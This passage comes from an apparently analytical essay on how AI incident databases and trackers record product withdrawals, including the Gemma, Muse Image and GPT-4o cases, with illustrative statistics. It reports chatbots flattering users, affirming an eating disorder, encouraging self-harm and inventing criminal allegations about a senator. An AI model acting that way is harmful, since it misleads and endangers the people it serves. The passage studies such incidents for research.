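| The company pulls the model and publishes an explanation | Response | Response |
| The company pulls the model and says nothing | No response | Response |
| The company explains the fault but takes no action | Response | Doubtful |
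| A regulator orders the model off the market | No response | Response |

This makes any time series of responses inconsistent. The monthly count could rise after October 2026 even if companies and regulators behaved as before. Researchers also can't assume that the editors have recoded older entries, because the new guide applies by default to new incidents and to those that editors are actively revising. Atherton and McGregor want any broad clean-up of old records to be a separate project with a defined scope.

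### The 163 tagged reports

The older definition didn't work well even while it was in force. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed a copy of the database downloaded on 10 March 2025, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports (3.4%) as responses, across 48 incidents. Twenty-five of those incidents had a single tagged report and one had 28, which is odd for a label meant for a company's official statement.

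The three researchers read all 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents and concluded that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the database's own definition. Some contained only a company's remark to a journalist or regulator, often blaming somebody else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by invented authors, for instance, a spokesperson for its publisher said that another company had supplied the articles. Other tagged reports described what victims, parents or legislators had done. For example, 21 tagged reports covered how families, the school, the police and politicians reacted after students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates.

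In 29% of the incidents with tagged responses, nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system, compared with 9.4% in the whole database. Most of these unattributed incidents involved deepfakes, and their anonymous makers are very unlikely to issue official statements, so the tags must have been recording something else.

Only five tagged reports were official, proactive statements. They included Knightscope's report, a Microsoft blog post about Tay, and a Google statement about historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini chatbot. It seems no company had submitted a response directly, and even these five lacked the technical detail other developers would need to avoid the same fault.

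The paper gives two totals for the tagged reports. Its results section describes the official statements as 5 out of 64, while its discussion gives 5 out of 163. The second total fits the headline finding of 97% (158 of 163), whereas the first would give 92% (59 of 64). The 64 may be left over from an earlier draft, but the paper does not explain it.

For a study of withdrawals, the treatment of Tay is more troubling than the arithmetic. Richards and colleagues describe Microsoft's blog post as its only response, although Microsoft had also taken the chatbot offline. Elsewhere they class temporarily disabling features among mostly insubstantial responses. That is fair for their purpose, which was to judge whether companies accepted responsibility. But a company that disables a feature at least shows where it thinks the problem is, and a researcher who discarded these cases as weak responses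 would lose much of the useful data.

The tagged incidents also underrepresent the companies most able to withdraw a system, which are those that control it and can switch it off centrally. The same organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. The second percentage comes from only 48 incidents, so the difference may be partly chance. Richards and colleagues also stress that their figures describe a database built from news reports, not AI harms in general.

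Their findings show that the editors were already tagging the reactions of people outside the responsible company by March 2025, more than a year before the written definition allowed it. Splitting the time series at October 2026 would therefore leave two practices mixed in the earlier part. It is safer to ignore the tags, read the attached reports, and recode every incident under one definition.

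### Withdrawals without documented harm

An event enters the AI Incident Database as an incident only if it caused or nearly caused harm. A withdrawal early enough to prevent both harm and near harm may never appear there.

The GPT-4o rollback comes close to this. Under the guide, editors do not automatically count a false or offensive chatbot answer as an incident. They look for something more, such as a person who relied on the answer, a psychological injury, or an unauthorised action. The user whose hunger pangs the chatbot affirmed was only pretending to have an eating disorder, so that conversation would probably not qualify by itself. An editor would need a case in which the flattery hurt someone.

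The removal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 might not qualify either. Atherton and McGregor generally exclude security weaknesses that nobody has exploited to cause harm. They also exclude ordinary loss of service, however many people it affects, unless it has a serious consequence such as interrupting emergency care. Under these rules, hundreds of millions of people losing a model for 19 days might not count as an incident.

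The database has a second category, the issue, for harm that has not yet happened or been detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed it in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because reports that failed the test for incidents were piling up in the review queue. An article about a precautionary withdrawal could be filed as an issue. However, the guide defines a response as an action taken because of an incident, so the database would include the article but have no label for the withdrawal itself.

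Near harm is a further complication because it depends on whether something outside the system prevented the harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an example. The 2026 guide contrasts two robots that start moving dangerously. The event is near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because then a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

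A developer's own rollback falls between these examples. Suppose a company's staff notice that an update gives dangerous medical advice and reverse the update before anyone follows the advice. The staff resemble the worker who cuts the power, but the guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and organisational workflows, so a monitoring team could count as one of the system's own safeguards. On that reading, a company that watched its products closely would have fewer entries, because its staff would stop many defects before they became incidents.

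A researcher can treat automatic shut-offs as part of the system and staff decisions as outside interventions. The guide does not make this distinction, so the coding notes should state that the researcher added it.

### The date on the record

The database's editors preferably date an incident to the day the harm occurred. If the harm was continuous, they use the day it first occurred, and for a connected series of events they use the date of the earliest one. If they can't establish any of these, they use the date of a recall, lawsuit or investigation and should explain the choice in a note. The next option is the date of the first public report of the harm, and the last resort is the publication date of the main source.

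Under these rules, the date of Waymo's San Antonio flood event would be 20 April 2026, regardless of the recall decision that week or the closures in May. This short gap hardly matters in annual figures. But if a system caused harm in November and its developer withdrew it in February, a chart based on incident dates would put the withdrawal in the wrong year.

The fallback makes the date column inconsistent, because a few records will give the date of a recall while most give the date of harm. Even the date of harm can be hard to find. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use, and the harm had no obvious end, since many children went into foster care.

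### The OECD's monitor and its reporting form

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor depends much less on human editors. It finds news coverage automatically and uses AI to write the summary and explain the classification. This can make withdrawals easier to notice. In autumn 2025 Google removed Gemma, an AI model that people can download and run themselves, from AI Studio, its website for developers. Gemma had produced false allegations of sexual misconduct against Marsha Blackburn, a US senator. The monitor's entry, *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator*, puts the withdrawal first.

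The entry counts as an incident because the false claims damaged the senator's reputation. Google's removal of Gemma had no effect on the classification. The entry has labels for the type of harm, the industry, the people affected and the AI system's task, but none for Google's response. A researcher could search headlines for words such as "suspends" and "pauses", but this would find the monitor's entry on OpenAI's pause of the unreleased Astra as well as the Gemma entry.

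A separate OECD project looked more promising because it drew on product recalls. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a form that governments could use to collect comparable reports. The project compiled 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own incident monitor, and its Global Portal on Product Recalls, which covers 47 jurisdictions. The form keeps 29 of these criteria, seven of them mandatory. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 were included because they supplied useful details.

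An annex describes the recall portal's 16 criteria in groups, without listing each one. Readers can still match the contents it mentions with the final form.

| In the recall portal | Closest criterion in the AI form | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the alert | Date of first known occurrence | The date of the recall disappears |
| Economies involved | Countries where the incident occurred | The form records where the harm happened, not where the product was recalled |
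| Description of the hazard | Description, harm type and severity | Little; all three are mandatory |
| Possible injuries | Quantification of harm | Optional, with deaths and injuries as categories |
| Action chosen in response | Action(s) taken | Optional, with broad categories |

The last row matters most for withdrawals. A person filling in the form can describe the action as prevention, mitigation, ceasing, remediation or something else. A pulled release would probably be "ceasing". A rollback could be "ceasing" or "remediation", and a customer who stopped using the product might also choose "ceasing". Perset and colleagues expect these details from people who work for the organisation that developed or deployed the system, so the form depends on companies' cooperation, as the AI Incident Database's original responses did. The form has no field for the date of the action.

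The form improves on the AI Incident Database in one way, by including an optional field for the system's name and version. A report could therefore record that OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o and kept the model in service. Atherton and McGregor only warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is also based on news reports. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) lists its fields, which include the system's name, developer, deployer and purpose, the harms, and "consequences, and responses". A withdrawal would fit in the last of these, alongside lawsuits, fines and apologies. The word "controversies" suggests that a withdrawal could enter this repository with weaker evidence of harm than the AI Incident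 Database requires, although the paper describes the repository's focus as systems that cause harm or are misused.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause, harm and severity. It does not gather incidents itself, so a withdrawal missing from the database is also missing from the tracker.

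*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a language model that first summarises each incident and classifies it by type of risk and harm. The model then rates severity in a second request, which contains only structured information about the harms because Mylius found that commentary from the original reports contributed to errors. This is sensible for rating severity, but it excludes the company's reaction, which no other field is meant to record. Spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

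The tracker can at least indicate how many incidents involve the kind of defect that might lead to a withdrawal. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents, and that the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. In a typical deepfake scam, the software does what its maker intended, so there may be no defect to remove. A rise in incidents therefore doesn't imply a rise in unrecorded withdrawals.

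### Mitigation tactics in 9,705 articles

Popchanovska and colleagues came closer than any of these trackers to coding withdrawals directly. They combined 9,705 news articles from the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to extract every action that an article described as a reaction to the problem. The model found such actions in 6,893 articles (6,902 in another passage of the paper). It then gave each article up to five labels from a list of 32, for a total of 23,994 labels.

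The list extends an earlier MIT taxonomy of measures for reducing AI risk, which was based on published frameworks. To find gaps in that taxonomy, Popchanovska and colleagues asked the model to propose categories from batches of extracted actions, then compared the proposals with the taxonomy by hand. One proposal, derived from the AI Incident Database, was "Service and feature shutdowns or rollbacks". It included taking a model offline, shutting down a specific bot, and removing an app from a store. It also included limiting the rollout of a problematic feature, but was otherwise close to a category for withdrawals.

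The final taxonomy does not keep that category. Its contents are spread over three labels, each of which also covers other things.

| Final label | Withdrawals it includes | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|
| System and feature restrictions | Taking a model offline; removing a feature | Retiring a product ("sunset"); blocking certain kinds of question |
| Usage and access limitations | Halting use in a country; suspending a model | Pausing a rollout; limiting a system to low-risk uses |
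| Market access restrictions | Removing a product from sale | Bans on government purchases; a company's promise not to sell |

Adding the counts for the three labels would overstate the number of withdrawals, because one withdrawal can receive more than one label and most prominent incidents have several articles. The total would also include retirements and restrictions that leave the product available.

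The researchers reviewed 300 randomly selected articles by hand and revised the model's instructions until they were satisfied. The share of labels in each category varied by only 1–3% between versions, which suggests that the overall distribution is stable. The model may still have mislabelled particular withdrawals, since errors in individual articles can cancel out in the totals.

The extracted actions may be more useful than the labels. Popchanovska and colleagues have published their data and code, so a researcher could search the extracted text for phrases such as "took offline", "suspended" or "rolled back", group the matches by incident, and read the original articles. The search should find the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which the airline suspended after a dispute over a refund, according to Popchanovska and colleagues.

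### The Gemma case under each set of rules

On Friday 31 October 2025, Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about false allegations generated by Gemma. A few hours later, Google announced it was pulling the model from AI Studio. In *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, Whitwam (2025) found the company vague about its reasons. Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports that Google blamed misuse of a model intended for developers.

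After Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, developers could still use it through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Downloaded copies also remained. In a second letter, quoted by her office in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn said that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, though that number may count repeated downloads by the same people. She also rejected Google's position that such errors are unavoidable in large language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough.

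Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an editor would first need to decide whether the false answers caused harm. Damage to a person's reputation counts, and the guide also gives the example of a false video of a political candidate that circulates and prompts an official complaint. A chatbot's false answer is a weaker case if only the person who asked saw it. Because the senator complained publicly, most editors would probably accept the incident and record the removal as containment. Under the older definition, the removal would not have been enough, and Google's brief announcement might not have explained enough to count as an official response.

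If nobody could establish when Gemma first produced the allegations, an editor might date the incident to the day of the senator's letter, which was also the day of the removal. Google would then appear to have dealt with the defect within hours, when the dates would show only how quickly it reacted to the letter.

| Tracker or coding scheme | The false allegations | The removal from AI Studio |
|---|---|---|
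| AI Incident Database, since October 2026 | Probably an incident | Response (containment) |
| AI Incident Database, older definition | Probably an incident | Response only if Google's announcement qualified |
| OECD monitor | Incident | In the headline, but with no field |
| OECD reporting form | Incident | "Ceasing", if someone fills in the optional field |
| AIAAIC | Incident | Part of the response field |
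| MIT tracker | Incident, if the AI Incident Database lists it | Nothing |
| Popchanovska and colleagues' labels | No label of their own | Up to three of the labels above, for each article |

The trackers would have coded the same defect and removal very differently if Google's own testers had found the allegations and the company had pulled Gemma before anyone complained. Atherton and McGregor exclude errors that stay inside testing, so the AI Incident Database would list an issue at most, with no response attached, and the MIT tracker would have no entry. The OECD could call the event a hazard, its term for something that could plausibly lead to harm, but its monitor would need a news article to find it.

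### Fields to add by hand

Existing trackers are useful for finding candidate cases, but a researcher has to add most of the information about each withdrawal. The Gemma case shows what that involves.

| Field to add | Entry for Gemma |
|---|---|
| Type of withdrawal | Pulled release, from one platform only |
| What people lost | Gemma in AI Studio |
| What stayed available | The programming interface and downloaded copies |
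| Date of removal | 31 October 2025 |
| Date of restoration | Blank, with the date of the last check |
| Who decided | Google, hours after a senator's letter |
| Defect | Invented criminal allegations, with links to fake news articles |
| Company's account | Misuse of a developer model; errors that all such models make |
| Other accounts | A failure of oversight, according to Blackburn |
| Documented harm | Damage to reputation, alleged by the person affected |
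| Tracker entries | ID or title in each tracker, with the date of the copy used |

The entry for what stayed available affects whether the case belongs on the list. People who used Gemma only through AI Studio lost access to it, so the removal counts as a withdrawal for that whole group, but a stricter compiler could reasonably call it a restriction.

The harm field should allow "none documented". The researcher can then use company announcements and release notes to add withdrawals that no tracker would include, and still separate them from the rest when comparing the list with a tracker.

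Restoration dates will take the most work. News outlets are much more likely to report a product's withdrawal than its return, and the only place to record a return in the AI Incident Database is the optional editor's note. The researcher will have to check the product's release notes and status pages, and recheck them for any entry still blank.

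## Selection by public visibility

A researcher can have complete records of every withdrawal on a list and still know nothing about the defects that never reached it. Those defects probably differ from the listed ones, which would make the list unrepresentative. Anyone can post a screenshot of an absurd generated picture, but a model that gives slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients may go unnoticed for years. If companies withdraw models, and trackers record the withdrawals, more often for easily seen defects than for equally severe hidden ones, this selection by visibility will mislead readers about which defects are common and how serious they are.

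### From defect to list entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to appear in a public incident database. A list of withdrawals adds a seventh, because the company must also remove the product. The table puts the removal decision after disclosure and gives an invented example of a failure at each filter.

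| Filter | What has to happen | How a defect can fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can detect it | Users see only their own answers, so nobody notices a pattern |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | A rejected loan applicant blames the bank's policy |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The user deletes the conversation |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | A customer has signed a confidentiality agreement |
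| Withdrawal (added here) | The company removes the product | The company keeps the product and adds a warning |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in a language that no contributor reads |
| Within scope | The report fits the database's definition | The company acted before anyone came to harm |

A company that finds a defect in its own logs may remove the product before any outsider has heard of the problem. When outsiders find the defect, publicity often makes the company act. Visibility then makes a withdrawal more likely and also makes people who track withdrawals more likely to hear about it.

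Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at successive filters multiply, so a moderate disadvantage at each filter becomes a large one by the end. A defect with a 90% chance of passing each of the seven filters reaches the list about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A defect with a 65% chance at each filter reaches it about 5% of the time, or roughly a tenth as often.

The incidents most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and obviously about AI, with victims who speak English and can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral. They contrast it with an imagined credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and eventually another system replaces the model without anyone naming the problem. The faulty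 model does go out of use, but even a compiler who heard about the withdrawal would take it for a routine retirement.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) suspect a similar bias in the 499 incidents they coded. They think news reports may over-represent sensational subjects such as deepfake impersonation. Faults in training data or safeguards may be under-represented, partly because companies have little reason to publish what they find in testing. They assigned 301 codes for problems with how people used a system and 118 for problems in development and evaluation. Some of that difference may be real, but misuse is also much easier to see from outside.

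Failures in private conversations are especially likely to go undetected. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025 chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million conversations with US users. Their search of the AI Incident Database for the same year found 12 matching incidents, six of them about individual people. The estimate applies OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, and many of the conversations may not have led to injury, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still have been about 40,000 such conversations.

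### One hundred invented defects

To see how these filters can distort a list, suppose AI products have 100 defects, of which 20 are severe. Visible defects reach the list with probability 0.5 and hidden ones with probability 0.05, whatever their severity.

| Kind of defect | Number | Chance of reaching the list | Expected entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and mild | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Hidden and mild | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
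| Visible and severe | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Hidden and severe | 15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Total | 100 | | 34.25 |

On average, the list will have 34.25 entries, of which 3.25, or about 9%, will be severe. The true share is 20%, so a reader of the list would think severe defects are less than half as common as they are.

The list in this example underrepresents severe defects because 75% of them are hidden, compared with 25% of the mild ones, not because anyone ignores them on purpose. If the same proportion of each were hidden, the list would still miss most defects, but it would give the right share of severe ones. A longer list wouldn't correct this. With 1,000 defects in the same proportions, there would be about 340 entries and the severe share would still be 9%.

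A compiler who knew the two probabilities of reaching the list could correct the result by dividing each expected count by the matching probability. For severe defects, 2.5 / 0.5 gives 5 and 0.75 / 0.05 gives 15, for the true total of 20. In practice nobody knows the probabilities, and the correction depends on very few entries. There is about a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) that none of the 15 hidden severe defects reaches the list, which would leave the compiler with nothing to scale up.

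Another approach is to calculate how wrong the list could be. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends Manski bounds, which give the range of answers the missing cases allow. If the list has 34 of the 100 defects and three of those are severe, the other 66 could all be mild or all be severe, so the true share of severe defects is between 3% and 69%. That range is too wide to be much use, and calculating it requires knowing that there are 100 defects.

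### An Instagram feature and GPT-4o

Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, on 7 July 2026. One feature let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a new picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports objections from privacy advocates and celebrities' representatives. According to the OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), Meta had opted account holders in automatically and did not notify them when someone used their photos.

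Meta dropped the feature that Friday. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, quotes the company's admission that the feature "missed the mark". According to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool preps Muse Image for advertisers*, Meta announced the withdrawal at 3:45 pm Pacific time in an update to its original launch post. Someone who checked only for new company posts could have missed the update, but the press coverage made that unlikely.

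It is unclear from the coverage whether Meta pulled the feature or only paused its rollout. Meta's statement called the feature "no longer available", which suggests that Meta pulled it. But Lacsina reports in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* that Meta told TechCrunch it had paused the rollout and would decide later whether to reintroduce the feature.

The episode also appears twice in the OECD's monitor, on 8 July for the objections and on 12 July in *Meta Withdraws AI Tool Over Instagram Photo Privacy Backlash* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues explain that the monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can split long-running stories into several entries. This further favors visible defects, because a story that stays in the news for a week can count more than once.

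The other case lasted much longer. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*.

OpenAI and the OECD's monitor give different reasons for the retirement. OpenAI's announcement says that newer models have the qualities people liked in GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It does not mention the lawsuits. The monitor's machine-written summary and its explanation of the classification both say that OpenAI retired the model in response to the harms.

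The details of the retirement fit OpenAI's account better. The company retired GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, and it kept GPT-4o available to developers through its API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) adds that business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI would probably not have made these exceptions if it had decided the model was too dangerous to offer.

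The lawsuits may still have mattered, because a company that is being sued has good reason not to describe a product's retirement as a response to the alleged harm. The 0.1% figure is also limited evidence of low demand. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested. Low use therefore partly reflects OpenAI's decision about who could choose the model. ChatGPT also had roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

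On this evidence, the end of GPT-4o is still a retirement, and the OECD's version belongs under "other accounts". A list of withdrawals therefore includes the Instagram feature, an image tool that used people's photos without asking. It omits the retirement of GPT-4o, a chatbot that allegedly contributed to deaths, so someone studying the list would learn nothing from that case.

Anyone could try the Instagram feature on a stranger's photo and see the result. The alleged harm from GPT-4o took place in private conversations, and connecting it to a death is much harder. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. The paper notes that a conversation can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold.

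The two cases differ in more than visibility, however. Meta's feature was three days old, so few people depended on it, whereas some GPT-4o users were deeply attached to the model. Their protest in August 2025 was also public pressure, and it brought the model back. The lawsuits had made the GPT-4o case public by the time it ended, but whether the model had caused the deaths was still disputed.

GPT-4o's own history offers a closer comparison. When its April 2025 update produced flattery that anyone could capture in a screenshot, OpenAI reversed the update within days. The lawsuits concern a related tendency whose alleged effects built up in private, and the model stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. Both cases involve the same company and model, but the remedies differed. In April 2025 OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore.

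### A test of visibility against severity

Two cases can illustrate selection by visibility but can't establish it. Testing it properly would require rating the visibility and severity of each incident in a large set, recording whether a withdrawal followed, and checking which of the two ratings better predicts withdrawals.

Mylius has already applied a severity scale to the AI Incident Database. The scale has ten categories: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, violations of rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes an export of these data with three ratings per category, for direct, indirect and inferred harm. At 30 ratings per incident, the export's 44,940 ratings cover 1,498 incidents.

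A researcher shouldn't add the ratings into one score. They are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy equals a 4 for physical harm. Comparing incidents within one category is safer, as is setting a threshold in each category and calling an incident severe if it passes any of them. The direct ratings are the best starting point because they require the least guesswork.

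The researcher has to code the other two variables by hand:

- Withdrawal: did the supplier remove the model, version or feature within, say, 90 days of the first public report? Incidents with no identifiable supplier should be excluded, or anonymous deepfakes will fill the "no" column.
- Visibility: could an outsider recognise the defect from a single output or from the product's public description? A defect counts as hidden if finding it takes company logs, results from many users, or a long private conversation.

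The coders who judge visibility should not know whether a withdrawal followed. Otherwise they may decide that a defect must have been obvious because the company acted on it.

Suppose the coding produced these invented results.

| Kind of incident | Incidents | Followed by a withdrawal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and mild | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| Visible and severe | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Hidden and mild | 50 | 4 | 8% |
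| Hidden and severe | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Withdrawals are four times as common after visible incidents as after hidden ones, at both levels of severity. They are only 1.25 times as common after severe incidents as after mild ones. This pattern would support selection by visibility, but the groups are so small that the effect of severity could easily be due to chance.

An unmeasured factor might still explain the fourfold difference. For example, visible defects may tend to occur in new features that a company can drop easily. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* describes the E-value, the minimum strength such a factor would need to explain the whole difference. For a risk ratio RR, the E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), which here gives 4 + √12 ≈ 7.5. The factor would therefore have to be linked to both visibility and withdrawal by risk ratios of at least 7.5 each. A weaker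 factor could explain part of the difference.

Errors in the severity ratings are a more awkward problem. Mylius found that the model's ratings differ from a human's more often in qualitative categories, such as rights violations, than in countable ones. Random errors put some mild incidents in the severe group and some severe ones in the mild group, which makes severity look less important than it is. The test could then favour visibility only because the coders measured it more carefully. Rating a sample of the incidents by hand would show how large this effect is.

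The test also covers only incidents in the database. A lawsuit or an investigation probably publicised any hidden defect recorded there, so these defects are less hidden than most. Comparing them with visible ones will probably understate how much visibility matters overall.

### Measuring publicity

Whether outsiders could see a defect and how much attention it received are separate questions, and a researcher may want to measure both. The number of reports attached to each incident in the AI Incident Database is an imperfect measure of attention because it depends heavily on who collected the reports. In the copy that Richards and colleagues analysed, this number ranged from 1 to 58. They found that one prolific submitter often adds many of the reports on an incident, and one such person described stopping when new articles had nothing to add or when time ran out.

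Later figures confirm how few people do this work. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions to the database, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. An incident may therefore have 20 reports because it was widely covered in the news, or because one contributor had time to submit many of them.

The count has another flaw for this test, because the withdrawal itself attracts coverage. If ten newspapers cover a company's decision to pull a product, the incident may gain ten reports that could not have influenced that decision. Any measure of publicity therefore has to stop at the date of the withdrawal.

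Search data are one alternative. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google Trends to separate changes in risk from bursts of public attention. A researcher studying withdrawals could compare searches for the product and the problem in the days before the company acted. This works better for a product with a distinctive name, such as Muse Image, than for a model that millions of people search for every day.

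### Evidence on who discloses incidents

For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), two researchers coded 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAIC repository, recording details such as who first made each one public. The paper reports that victims and the general public were the largest group to disclose incidents, while AI developers and the organisations using their systems rarely did so.

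The same study has a code for restricting or abandoning the use of an AI system, whether the organisation acted voluntarily, after complaints and boycotts, or because of legal sanctions. This is close to a record of withdrawals, although it also includes bans and partial restrictions. The study's data is public, so someone could check whether abandonment was more common after victims spoke out than after, for example, a regulator's report. They would still have to add severity ratings, because the study mainly distinguishes harm to individuals from harm to groups and society.

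*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares incidents with what companies disclosed in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which listed companies must describe risks that matter to investors. For 1,901 incidents, filings were available from both before and after the event. The company reported the incident itself in only 33 of these cases, or 1.7%.

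That figure doesn't cover blog posts, and the study leaves out OpenAI because it did not file such reports. OpenAI's two unusually informative posts about the sycophantic update would therefore not have counted. But the filings show which kinds of harm companies are willing to discuss. They mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

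The researchers also describe three corrective actions. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot My AI. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute all three actions to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. They chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how often companies act without such pressure. Quiet, unprompted product removals would be hard to find with their method.

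A company's openness also affects whether it appears on a list. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, warns that its counts partly reflect who publishes and that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible. A defect can be visible because of where it occurred or because the company chose to disclose it. Researchers should code these cases separately, since only a defect known through disclosure would have stayed hidden at a more secretive company.

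### When severe harms are easy to see

The case for selection by visibility is weakened by the fact that severe harms attract attention too. A fatal crash brings police, reporters and usually a regulator. Mengesha and colleagues include a driverless car's fatal collision among the incidents most likely to enter a database, alongside the viral chatbot. In fields like driverless cars, severity and visibility largely coincide.

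If the 100-defect example is changed so that 15 of the 20 severe defects are visible and five are hidden, the expected list has 7.75 severe entries out of 38.75, which is the correct 20%. If 19 are visible and one is hidden, the severe share of the list rises to about 24%, which overstates how common severe defects are. Selection by visibility can therefore bias a list in either direction, depending on whether severe defects are more or less likely to be visible than other defects.

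Company filings offer some support for this view. Allmendinger and colleagues found 36 system failures from 2016–19 whose type of risk the company had disclosed, and all of them involved Tesla, whose driver-assistance features can cause crashes on public roads. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 39% of system failures in that period and 81% in 2024–26. Defects that hurt a company's business are becoming harder to overlook, and they are also the ones a company can most easily fix by withdrawing a product.

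Severe harms are probably more visible when they happen quickly and someone has a duty to investigate them. A crash is sudden and has a location, unlike the slight disadvantages a scoring system imposes on thousands of people or a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. Li and colleagues note that harms without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in databases that define an incident as one event. A researcher should therefore run the severity test separately for each field. If the effect were strong among chatbots and absent among driverless cars, a combined test would show a moderate effect that was wrong for both.

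### Estimating what two lists both miss

The bounds in the 100-defect example required the total number of defects, which nobody knows. Capture-recapture estimates such a total from two incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many fish in a second catch are marked. Epidemiologists also use it, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies of tuberculosis in Portugal and of cases missing from a cancer registry.

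Suppose list A has 40 withdrawals, list B has 30, and 12 appear on both. List A therefore contains 12 of B's 30 entries, or 40%. If B is a fair sample of all withdrawals, A should contain about 40% of those too. Its 40 entries would then be 40% of the total:

N = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different withdrawals, so the estimate implies that both missed another 42.

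The calculation depends on matching the entries correctly. If a researcher fails to recognise four of the 12 shared withdrawals, perhaps because the lists use different product names, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 150. Duplicates such as the two Instagram entries also need merging first.

It also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a withdrawal more likely to be on the other. This condition is harder to meet. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many of their sources, mostly news. Suppose there are 100 withdrawals, and 50 of them made the news. List A includes 70% of those in the news and 10% of the rest, while list B includes 50% and 10%.

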